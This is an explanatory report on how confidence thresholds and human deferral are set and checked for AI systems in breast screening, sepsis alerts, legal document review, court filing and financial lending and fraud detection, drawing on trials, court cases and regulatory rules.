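Three large prospective studies used fixed thresholds. The first is PRAIM, the German study that released, deferred and flagged mammograms. The second is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the third, a 2026 trial in Córdoba, Spain. In the last two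 columns, the first figure is for screening with AI and the second is for ordinary double reading.

| Study | Source of the threshold | Effect on reading | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women called back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | older German data, chosen to tag about 60% as normal | 56.7% tagged as normal, but radiologists read them all | 6.7 / 5.7 | 3.7% / 3.8% |
| MASAI | vendor's preset scale | about 92% read once, 7.2% read twice because of a high score | 6.4 / 5.0 | 2.1% / 1.9% |
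| Córdoba | vendor's preset scale | 63.6% unread, the rest read twice | 7.3 / 6.3 | 5.5% / 4.8% |

All three found more cancers with AI, but they support different conclusions about thresholds.

In PRAIM, the share tagged as normal stayed close to its target across 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers, even though the vendor updated the AI models three times during the study. The vendor also monitored the predictions live, which may have helped. The comparison of detection rates is weaker, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this while the study was under way and had to change their statistical analysis to correct for it.

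They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary reading, instead of 17.6% higher, and call-backs would have been 15.0% lower, instead of 2.5% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had called back 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving those examinations unread would have spared 1,885 women without cancer a call-back but delayed 20 diagnoses.

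In MASAI, one radiologist read each examination that the software, Transpara, scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one it scored 10. The vendor had preset the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. This mismatch did little harm, because the threshold determined only whether one or two radiologists read an examination. If a full tenth had scored 10, radiologists would have done about 1,500 more readings, and the total reduction in readings would have been about 43% instead of 44.2%.

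MASAI's radiologists could also overrule the software. They were supposed to call back women with scores above 9.8 unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of the 655 women who scored that high. Calling back all of them automatically would have added about 400 women.

The final results are reassuring about missed cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. At least one person read every examination, so these results don't justify releasing low-scoring examinations unread.

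The Córdoba trial tested this with the same version of Transpara. Examinations scoring from 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading, but every examination also had an ordinary double reading, so no patient's care depended on the software alone. On the vendor's scale, about 70% of examinations should have scored 7 or less, but only 63.6% did. The radiologists therefore had to read 36.4% of the examinations instead of 30%. A hospital that had planned its staffing from the preset scale would have needed about a fifth more reading time.

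Call-backs rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so on this measure the AI group failed the trial's test for being no worse than ordinary reading. The threshold for release can't have caused the increase, because all of the AI group's call-backs came from higher-scoring examinations, which two radiologists read with the software's marks in view.

The released examinations included 11 cancers that the ordinary double reading found. Nine were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays. Based on the reported workloads, that is about 10 missed cancers per 10,000 released tomosynthesis examinations and 2 per 10,000 released ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to the 1.7 per 10,000 in PRAIM. With only 11 cancers, the difference between the two kinds of image is uncertain, and it may arise because radiologists find more subtle cancers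 on tomosynthesis. Even so, a hospital that uses both should check each one separately before releasing any examinations.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies, and all but one of those that used a cut-off took the vendor's default or fixed the cut-off in advance. Small differences in the cut-off can matter a great deal. In a Danish simulation included in the review, Transpara replaced one of two radiologists on 257,671 examinations. Raising the cut-off from 9.57 to 9.71 reduced call-backs from 3.36% to 2.71% and cancer detection from 5.53 to 5.13 per 1,000 examinations, which amounts to about 1,700 fewer call-backs and about 100 fewer cancers detected.

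Transpara's scores have changed since these trials. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 examinations and reports that the AUROC for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 to 0.976. Even with the better ranking, a hospital still needs to recheck its cut-off on its own examinations.

That check is possible before launch. ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* describes a programme that uses Mirai, the open model from the automation study in the previous section, to select women for faster assessment. The researchers first ran Mirai on more than 114,000 archived mammograms to make sure the high-risk group would not overwhelm the clinic.

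### Sepsis alerts and rejected eye photographs

Before the pandemic, many American hospitals used a model from Epic, the company that supplied their electronic records, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that when COVID-19 arrived, daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis on which the model depended.

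We cannot tell from the alert counts how many of the extra alerts were false, because many COVID-19 patients were seriously ill. But this model had a deeper problem than the mammography programs, with an AUROC of only 0.63 in a separate test at Michigan, published in 2021. At a threshold within the vendor's recommended range, it raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of alerts only by missing more patients. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

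A Google study in Thailand, published in 2020, shows how abstention can burden patients. Nurses at 11 clinics photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and Google's system checked the photographs for retinal damage. The system abstained when a photograph did not meet its quality standard. It rejected 393 of the first 1,838 photographs (21%), often because the rooms were too bright for good ones. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean losing a day's work, and nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs of eyes that looked healthy to them.

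The system's developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid errors. Rejecting a poor image carries no penalty in the laboratory, but in a rural clinic the rejection penalty, r in Chow's rule, includes the patient's journey and the risk that the patient never makes it. A darker room or a second photograph was often a better remedy than changing the threshold. In a later trial in Thailand, published in 2022, the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for local retina specialists, with almost the same specificity.

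### Language models in clinics and prescriptions

Language models in medicine often use escalation rules instead of a numerical confidence score. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The tool reviews a clinician's notes during a visit and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns, yellow means advice the clinician can choose to read, and red means a possible safety problem the clinician must review before continuing.

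The clinician always makes the decision, so coverage is zero. The threshold between yellow and red instead determines which cases get more of the clinician's attention. If that threshold is too low, clinicians learn to dismiss the alerts, as they often do with warnings about drug interactions.

In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported results from 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. Much of the benefit depended on how clinicians responded to red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from about 35–40% to 20% after Penda coached its staff and followed up on ignored alerts. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study is good evidence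 for this kind of alert, but it did not test whether the model could detect when its advice was unreliable.

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic goes further, because the model can act alone. The state announced in January 2026 that the system could renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The list excludes painkillers that can be abused, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The system asks the patient questions and passes the case to a doctor if it is uncertain. Doctors also review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can renew drugs of that class without review.

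By the earlier calculation, 250 renewals without an error would put the error rate in that class below 1% with 90% confidence, and one error would raise the bound to about 1.6%. It also makes sense to start again with each class, because a model that handles blood-pressure tablets well may be worse with antidepressants. The bound depends on the doctors noticing mistakes, and later renewals would need random audits.

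Doctronic supported its application with a comparison on 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plan matched the doctors' plan 99.2% of the time. Four disagreements in 500 cases give an upper bound of about 1.6% on the disagreement rate. But those cases came from a different task, and matching a doctor's plan does not make a decision correct. The local reviews of actual renewals are therefore better evidence for the threshold than this pre-launch figure.

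### Who may change a threshold after approval

A hospital may not be free to change a bad threshold that is part of an approved medical device, because the manufacturer is responsible for it and regulators may have to approve the change. Hospitals have more freedom over how they use the device's output. In MASAI, two radiologists read examinations that Transpara scored 10. This rule was part of the screening workflow, so a programme could extend it to scores of 9 without altering Transpara.

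In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A new threshold for calling patients back could easily be such a change. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device, and then to make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

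The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, including whether they apply to every site or only to some.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, with the results that it has to achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the risks will be controlled.

For a mammography program, a plan might let the manufacturer move the threshold within a stated range at each new hospital, provided that sensitivity on a set number of local cancers stays above a limit. Such a plan could cover a change like the London reset, and Kelly and colleagues mention these plans as a way to support continuous monitoring. Their own rule would probably need strengthening first, because it used call-back rates and arbitrations but set no limit on missed cancers. If a change falls outside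 the plan or fails its tests, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA or leave the device as it is.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also puts the manufacturer in charge. For most diagnostic software, an independent *notified body* must assess the device before sale and approve the manufacturer's later changes if they could affect safety or performance. A hospital or distributor that modifies a device in a way that could affect its compliance can take on the manufacturer's legal obligations. Adjusting a threshold as the instructions allow does not have this effect, since the assessment already covers the permitted settings.

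The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. If a provider describes future changes to a high-risk system in advance and the original assessment covers them, they do not count as a "substantial modification" that would require a new assessment. The Act's requirements for AI in medical devices do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Until the requirements apply, manufacturers must agree on changes with their notified body under the existing device rules.

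*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer* considers letting users set the threshold themselves, but warns that many centres lack the data or expertise to do it well. It proposes national datasets and a national framework for setting thresholds. This would suit breast screening, where many hospitals use the same few machines and each sees only a handful of cancers a month. A national body could measure the effect of a new machine or software version once and have the manufacturer issue a tested threshold to every hospital that uses it. Each hospital would still need to check its own call-back rate in the first weeks, because two London services with the same software needed different corrections.

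## Law: thresholds in document review, court filing and legal research

The two sides in an American lawsuit often negotiate the threshold, whereas a hospital usually gets one from a manufacturer. If the sides can't agree, a judge decides. Each side must hand over the documents covered by the other's requests, called *responsive* documents, and the search may cover millions of emails and files. In *technology-assisted review* (TAR), software scores each document by how likely it is to be responsive, and no lawyer reads those below a threshold. These unread documents are the accepted cases, because they are classified as not responsive on the model's score alone. A federal judge first approved the method in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

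### How a team picks the threshold

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) sets out a common procedure, for Uber's documents in lawsuits over sexual assaults on passengers:

1. Lawyers label documents as responsive or not. The software learns from the labels and ranks the unread documents.
2. Lawyers read down the ranking from the top, and the software keeps updating it.
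3. They pause once two or more consecutive batches, with at least 1,000 documents in total, contain 10% or fewer responsive ones. The score they have reached serves as the threshold.
4. They check random samples to estimate how many responsive documents they missed. If the result is poor, the two sides discuss further review.

Step 3 implicitly sets how much reading is worth doing to find one more responsive document. At a yield of 10%, lawyers read ten documents to find one, so stopping makes sense only if finding it is worth less than the effort of reading ten. But the yield doesn't measure how many responsive documents remain unread.

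The *countdown method* estimates the total number of responsive documents in advance. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 documents from a million contains ten responsive ones. The estimated total is 10,000, so a team aiming to find 75% stops at 7,500. But the 95% interval for the total runs from about 4,800 to 18,300. At the low end, the team would read the whole collection without reaching 7,500, and at the high end it would stop after finding only 41%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls the method seriously flawed, partly because it ignores this sampling error.

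*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) updates the estimate during the review, using a statistical method for estimating population size. A cautious version takes the 95% interval into account before stopping. In simulations, it found about as many relevant documents as earlier methods did, with less reading.

### Estimating recall

*Recall* is the share of all responsive documents that the review found. The *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), by Maura Grossman, the special master (a court-appointed expert) in a chicken price-fixing case, required the parties to estimate recall from three random samples totalling 3,000 documents. A lawyer who knows the case labels each document without seeing which group it came from or its earlier label. The table applies the order's formula to an invented collection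 of one million documents.

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responsive | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Read by a person and labelled not responsive | 150,000 | 500 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Not read | 800,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 12,000 |

Estimated recall is 45,000 / (45,000 + 3,000 + 12,000) = 75%. The *elusion rate*, the share of unread documents that are responsive, is 30 / 2,000 = 1.5%. This rate is the selective risk of the model's decisions to discard documents. Lawyers call the check on the unread documents an *elusion test*.

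Each responsive document in the unread sample represents 400 in the unread pile, so small differences in the sample matter. The 95% interval for the elusion rate is about 1.0% to 2.1%, or between 8,100 and 17,100 missed documents in the pile. The interval for recall, which also includes the uncertainty from the other two samples, is roughly 69% to 81%. If the parties had agreed on a minimum of 75%, they couldn't tell from this sample whether the review met it. Halving the width of the interval would require sampling about four times as many documents.

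Grossman's order treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The Uber order uses similar wording, because a review's adequacy also depends on what the missed documents contain. Missing 12,000 near-duplicates may do no harm, but missing one email in which an executive admits fault does. Grossman's order also requires validation when people do all the reading, so the requirement isn't limited to software.

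These estimates apply only to the documents that entered the review. If a keyword search kept 80% of the responsive documents and the review found 75% of those, the whole process found 60%. The Uber order therefore has the parties agree on ways to check "end-to-end" recall, measured from the collection before any filtering.

### When a low elusion rate is misleading

An elusion rate says little about recall unless the reader also knows how many responsive documents the review found. If the review found F documents and left N unread with an elusion rate of e, recall is

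F / (F + e · N),

assuming that people labelled the documents they read correctly. The table uses a collection of one million documents, of which 900,000 remain unread, and an elusion rate of 1%. The review has missed 9,000 responsive documents in every row.

| Responsive documents found | Share of the collection that is responsive | Elusion rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81,000 | 9.0% | 1% | 90% |
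| 27,000 | 3.6% | 1% | 75% |
| 9,000 | 1.8% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1% | 10% |

A limit on elusion alone can therefore be almost meaningless. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes a protocol the parties negotiated in *James v. Cerebras*. The limit is an expected elusion rate of at most 3%. It is checked on a sample with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which requires at most about 2,400 documents. All four reviews in the table would probably pass. If 1% of a collection were responsive, software that discarded every document would also pass, with a recall of zero.

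Software can also meet an accuracy target without finding any relevant documents. In a 2025 case, *Everlast Roofing v. Wilson*, a judge recommended search parameters that reach "a 95% accuracy rate", according to eDiscovery Today's *In An Epic of Dysfunctional Discovery, Court Suggests TAR* (2025). If 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, software that discarded everything would be 99% accurate.

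Recall is the better measure, but estimating it takes a lot of reading when responsive documents are rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) refers to a simple random sample containing about 385 relevant documents, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. If 1% of documents are relevant, lawyers have to read about 38,500 to find that many. Sampling each pile separately, as in the chicken case, requires reading fewer documents but gives a wider confidence interval when most of the missed documents are in a large unread pile.

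### Why each lawsuit needs its own threshold

Document review software learns what "responsive" means from particular lawyers answering particular requests, so a score of 60 in one case does not necessarily mean the same as a score of 60 in another. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) collects protocols with different requirements. In litigation over 3M's military earplugs, lawyers had to read every document with a score above 56 out of 100. A protocol for lawsuits over the blood-pressure drug valsartan required lawyers to review at least 15% of the collection and reach a recall of at least 80%, while one for a case against LG Electronics required 75% recall. Lawyers in each case drew new samples because a good result in an earlier case was no evidence about the next.

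The wrong threshold can leave out documents that a party should produce, as happened in *BCBSM v. Walgreen*. Insurers suing the pharmacy chain applied a model to nearly three million documents. In August 2022, they told the court that their production was substantially complete, with fewer than 18,000 documents. Walgreens knew that some of the same insurers had produced about 140,000 in a related suit against CVS, and it identified specific documents that were missing. The insurers admitted that these had scored below their threshold, which eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026) puts at 64 points.

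The insurers then produced more than 280,000 further documents. A court-appointed expert had Walgreens label samples and had the insurers retrain their model on those labels, which uncovered another 77,003. The first production was only about 5% of the eventual total. *Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* (Boehning and Toal, 2026) reports that the court awarded Walgreens nearly $400,000 in fees and expenses. The threshold was only part of the problem, because the insurers had also narrowed their definition of "responsive" during the review, made arithmetic mistakes and left more than 500,000 documents out of both the software review and the manual review.

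A single case can also contain several domains. The US Justice Department's model agreement excludes files without text from TAR and requires separate training for foreign-language documents. In *Epic v. Apple*, 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple produced were versions of one automatic email about iTunes content. Epic argued that overall recall could exceed 75% while recall on the other documents was 57%. That is possible, because if Apple had found all of those emails and 1.6 million of about 2.8 million other responsive documents, overall recall would have been 76%. The final order excluded from validation any document that made up more than 2% of the collection.

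### Who decides what counts as responsive

Recall estimates depend on relevance labels, which usually come from the side that wants to disclose less. Grossman (2024), who was the court's expert in the Walgreens case, argues that these estimates are valid only when relevance is judged independently, which rarely happens in litigation.

According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), the commission in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber* thought Uber was producing too few documents and asked the judge to raise the required recall from 75% to 85%. In a July 2026 ruling, he refused because the production deadline was 11 days away. But he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 training documents that its reviewers had labelled not responsive, so that the commission could check the labels.

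That sample could matter more than the ten points of recall. Uber's reviewers had labelled about 10% of documents responsive. If 15 of the 300 sampled documents were responsive, the reviewers would have missed about 45 responsive documents in every 1,000 and correctly labelled at most 100. A model trained and tested on their labels could then reach a measured recall of 75% while finding only about 52% of the responsive documents.

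### Language models as reviewers

Language models can now make the final decision on each document without learning from lawyers' labels. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn disclosed that it would use Relativity aiR, a tool built on OpenAI models, for 204,444 documents. Lawyers describe in writing what counts as responsive, the tool returns a recommendation with its reasons, and people check samples from each category. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that two lawyers, one of them the retired judge who decided *Da Silva Moore*, consider the June 2026 order the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role. But the plaintiffs never challenged that role, so the judge didn't have to rule on it.

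The plaintiffs asked for error rates and elusion estimates. The judge refused because LinkedIn had already made the disclosures required by the parties' protocol and the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency in the production. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) supports the ruling on the grounds that generative AI is just another predictive engine in an established process. That argument is sound as far as the process goes, since sampling is still needed whichever engine is used. But it is a weak reason to keep the results private, because only LinkedIn can sample the discarded documents. Walgreens could show a deficiency because it had a related lawsuit for comparison, which most litigants lack.

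The tool also scores each document's relevance (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*). The published accounts of *Schulte* don't give a score threshold, a recall estimate or an elusion rate. Public measurements of how accurately language models do this work in real lawsuits are hard to find, so the order is evidence of legal acceptance rather than of accuracy. DLA Piper (2026) advises companies to keep measuring elusion and recall even when they don't have to disclose them.

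Other parties have agreed to more openness. The *Cerebras* protocol requires disclosure of the model version and every prompt, and notice of any later prompt change within three business days. A new prompt can shift the scores as much as a new model can, so the team should also draw a new sample after each change. The parties in a federal discrimination case against Tesla agreed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Second Stipulated Order Re* (2025), to discuss a statistically sound way to measure recall if either used such tools in place of lawyers, but they did not set a minimum recall.

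Courts may still require human review where the parties promised it. *Review Documents Per the TAR Protocol* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) describes a 2025 dispute in which a court required Sares Regis, a property company, to carry out the review in its protocol instead of producing whatever the model predicted was responsive. In December 2025, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal accepted AI as a supplement to human review, a smaller role than LinkedIn's tool had.

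### Court filings without a clerk

Court clerks check incoming filings, extract details such as the case number and enter each document in the court's record. Some offices now use software for this and have staff review doubtful filings. *On the Docket*, an article by the vendor Tyler Technologies, puts the volume in Palm Beach County, Florida, at more than 50,000 documents a month. The county started by automating simple, common filings and later added other case types. The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) lists AI uses that include processing court records and reviewing applications from people who can't afford court fees.

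Neither account gives a threshold, a required accuracy or separate settings for different document types. Smart Cities Connect describes a similar system in Charlotte County, also in Florida, where staff review any filing "in question". It doesn't explain what score or rule makes a filing questionable. These public descriptions support the claim that the offices automate filings, but provide no evidence of how well their thresholds work.

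The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* describes software used in Texas to check electronic filings. The software was right about 60% of the time at first. After it learned from each clerk's office's own data and from staff corrections, its accuracy rose to almost 95%, which the centre considers better than human performance. The court started with one case type and added others as its confidence in the software grew. In effect, the court deferred every filing in a new domain until it had labels from that domain.

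The account doesn't define accuracy or separate the filings that the software accepted alone from those that staff reviewed. If 5% of 50,000 monthly filings were wrong, the record would gain 2,500 errors a month if staff never saw them, but might gain only a few if staff caught most of them. A wrong document title is easier to fix than the public release of a sealed document, so the two should have different thresholds under the earlier cost formula.

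The Texas software's higher coverage also created an unexpected backlog later in the process. The software approved filings all weekend, and on Monday mornings staff found two and a half days' worth waiting for the next step. The court now runs it only during business hours.

### Confidence in legal research tools

Lawyers also use language models to find and explain the law. Here a threshold would determine which answers a lawyer can rely on without checking the sources, but there is little evidence that any available confidence score is good enough for this.

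*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a possible substitute for confidence, which was how relevant an answer is to the question. All the models scored well, averaging between 0.73 and 0.82. But across individual answers, relevance had a correlation of only 0.08 with correctness, so a threshold on relevance would have removed errors hardly better than chance. Across models, the correlation was −0.46, and some of the models with the most relevant answers were among the least accurate. The test did not include the models' stated confidence, so it doesn't rule out a useful threshold on that.

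Matthew Dahl and colleagues reported in 2024 that general-purpose models of the time gave false answers to at least 58% of specific questions about American federal cases and struggled to predict their own mistakes. Varun Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial research tools that look up legal sources before answering, and reported in 2025 that the tools gave false or wrongly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

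Two of those tools had similar error rates over all questions, about 17%, but very different selective risk, the share of complete answers that were wrong. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, so about one in five of its complete answers was wrong. Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave an unsupported answer to more than 60% of questions, so at most 40% of its answers were complete, and more than two in five of those were wrong. Both products have changed since, and newer benchmarks such as *Legal Research Bench* (2026) test agents that carry out long research tasks.

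Even a real citation can be wrong for the case at hand. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether the source exists, supports the claim, applies in the right jurisdiction and is still in force. It also cites evidence that hallucination rates vary between jurisdictions.

Published tests don't appear to show whether a model's stated confidence changes with those differences between courts. The LegalBench results described earlier pool many legal tasks and don't separate jurisdictions. A law firm that wants a threshold would have to check a sample of the tool's answers for each combination of jurisdiction and question type. By the earlier binomial bound, 45 accepted answers without an error would support an error rate below 5% for one combination, so ten combinations would need 450. Until the firm has that evidence, its lawyers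 should check every source, whatever confidence the tool reports.

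## Finance: thresholds in lending, fraud detection and customer service

Lenders deferred cases long before anyone tested abstention in language models. A scorecard estimates each applicant's chance of default. The lender approves the safest applicants, declines the riskiest and refers those in between to an *underwriter*, an employee who examines the application in detail. The two thresholds that separate these groups follow from the same kind of cost comparison as Chow's rule.

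Let q be the chance of default, D the loss on a default, G the profit on a repaid loan, and c the full cost of a referral, including the underwriter's mistakes. Approving costs qD on average, and declining costs (1 − q)G in lost profit. If c is the same for every applicant, the lender should

approve if q < c/D, and decline if q > 1 − c/G.

With D = $5,000, G = $1,000 and c = $600, the lender approves applicants whose probability of default is below 12%, declines those above 40% and refers the rest. If a referral costs more than DG/(D + G), about $833 here, referring an applicant never lowers the expected cost, so the lender needs only one threshold, at G/(D + G), or 16.7%. These figures exclude the harm to applicants who could have repaid but didn't get the loan.

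### The FHA's referral rule

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures American lenders against mortgage defaults. Its scorecard, TOTAL, returns "Accept" or "Refer", and the lender's underwriter makes any decision to decline the loan. Under FHA's user guide, the lender is accountable for following the agency's rules whatever the scorecard recommends.

In January 2013, *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* from HUD, the housing department that includes the FHA, required manual underwriting for borrowers with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. Lenders had to change any "Accept" from TOTAL to "Refer" for these borrowers. Like the DERM option for patients with dark skin, this rule deferred a whole group regardless of the model's output. It also meant more paperwork, because lenders could not use the simpler documentation allowed for accepted loans.

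The FHA dropped the rule in August 2016 but partly reversed course in March 2019, when it updated TOTAL to refer more high-risk loans. The agency cited a fall in the average credit score to 670 in fiscal year 2018, the lowest since 2008 (FHA, 2019). It also noted that almost 25% of home-purchase loans went to borrowers whose debt payments exceeded half their income, and that the share among new loans was over 28% in January 2019. It said removing the 2013 rule had contributed to the increase in risky loans.

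These figures all describe inputs, so they don't show that TOTAL scored any borrower wrongly. Even if a scorecard is calibrated, the overall default rate can rise when riskier borrowers apply. But mortgages can take years to default, and an insurer that waited for the outcomes would have insured many more such loans by then.

This time the FHA did not publish the exact triggers (RealTrends, 2019). *The Wall Street Journal* reported the agency's estimate that 40,000 to 50,000 loans a year would be affected, or 4% to 5% of the mortgages it insured. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (2019), analysts expected that many of the flagged loans would never get FHA insurance. A referral can therefore have much the same effect as a refusal, especially if lenders avoid the extra work of manual underwriting. An evaluation of a referral band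 should include the number of referred applicants who eventually get a loan.

### Declined applicants leave no outcome

A lender eventually learns whether approved borrowers repay, but never learns whether declined applicants would have. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. The lender can tell from defaults that it approves too freely, but it can't tell from its records that it declines too many people. Referring applications to an underwriter doesn't solve the problem, because the underwriter's decision doesn't show whether an applicant would repay, and if the underwriter declines, the lender never finds out.

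The missing outcomes can also mislead a lender about the applicants it does approve. Suppose applicants with a certain score have a 30% chance of default. Underwriters approve the half with good savings, who default 15% of the time, and decline the other half, who would have defaulted 45% of the time. The lender's records therefore show a 15% default rate at that score. If the lender starts automatically approving everyone with that score, the default rate rises to 30%.

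The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally decline. The lender above, without underwriters, might sample a group with a predicted default rate of 22%. If the prediction is right, each loan loses 0.22 × $5,000 − 0.78 × $1,000 = $320 on average. A sample of 400 loans then costs $128,000 and measures the default rate to within about four percentage points. If the true rate is 12%, each loan earns $280 on average, and declining 10,000 such applicants a year was costing the lender $2.8 million. The sample should stay close to the threshold and the loans should be small, because a default also hurts the borrower.

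In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described a cheaper source of evidence. A lender that assigns applications to underwriters at random can use the lenient underwriters' loans to estimate how some of the applicants declined by strict ones would have repaid. This method doesn't work for applicants whom every underwriter would decline.

### Review capacity and the alert line

Fraud teams likewise approve, review or block each payment. In money-laundering checks, a score above the threshold raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to report the customer to the authorities.

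In both cases, the number of analysts often determines the threshold. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates how many analysts would be needed for a hypothetical number of transactions. Its model would raise about 255 alerts a day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 85 hours, which would require about 14 analysts with six productive hours a day. A set of fixed rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day and require nearly 30,000 analysts.

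*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, also bases its threshold on review capacity. It sets the threshold so that the alerts would keep five analysts fully busy, then assumes a team of six. The simulated analysts refuse 85% of the fraudulent payments they review from hijacked accounts, but only 55% of those where a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying. These rates are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a team short of time should review suspected hijackings first when the scores and amounts are equal.

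A threshold based on capacity doesn't show how many suspicious transactions fall below it. Banks can estimate this by testing on both sides of the line. In *above-the-line* testing, they check how many alerts just over the threshold were worth reporting. In *below-the-line* testing, analysts investigate a random sample of transactions just under it as if they had raised alerts. Suppose 12 of 200 sampled transactions above the line are suspicious and 8 of 200 below it are. Rates of 6% and 4% are too close to justify investigating one group and ignoring the other. Even if none of the 200 transactions sampled below the line were suspicious, the 90% upper bound on the suspicious rate would be 1.1%, so a band of 20,000 transactions could still contain about 230 suspicious ones.

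The US Justice Department said in 2018 that U.S. Bank had capped its money-laundering alerts according to staffing instead of risk. When the bank tested samples of transactions below its alert thresholds, between 30% and 80% of them had led to a suspicious-activity report. The bank stopped the tests instead of lowering the thresholds, and it paid $613 million in penalties for this and other failures. A company can reasonably accept some fraud losses when reviews would cost more, but a bank has a legal duty to report suspected laundering. If these tests keep finding suspicious cases, the bank needs more analysts or a better score.

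### How much auditing pays for itself

The analysts who audit automatically approved payments also handle the review queue. To find the best balance between the two tasks, Deng (2026) replayed public records of online payments, card payments and bitcoin transactions in date order in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* The system could approve payments without review only when an upper bound on the fraud rate among those payments, estimated from random audits, was below a limit.

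With a limit of 2% and labels arriving three days late, auditing 5% of online payments left people with 27.0% of all payments to review, including the audits. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2% because the extra evidence justified more automation. Auditing 20% and 30% raised the total to 29.5% and 37.6% because the audits took more work than they saved.

On one day, the system had 6,643 usable audits with 85 frauds, which gave an upper bound of 1.91% on the fraud rate. It approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments and left the other 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the 2,777 approved payments, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

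The 2% limit is less protective than it sounds. Only 3.7% of online payments in the test were fraudulent, so the 84% that were automatically approved contained about a third of the frauds. In a separate test on synthetic applications for bank accounts, the fraud rate was 1.3%, so approving every application would have met the limit, and the system automated 99% of decisions. As in cancer screening, the better target is the share of frauds that the system lets through. Amounts also matter, because fraud made up about three times as large a share of the money in approved card payments as of the transactions.

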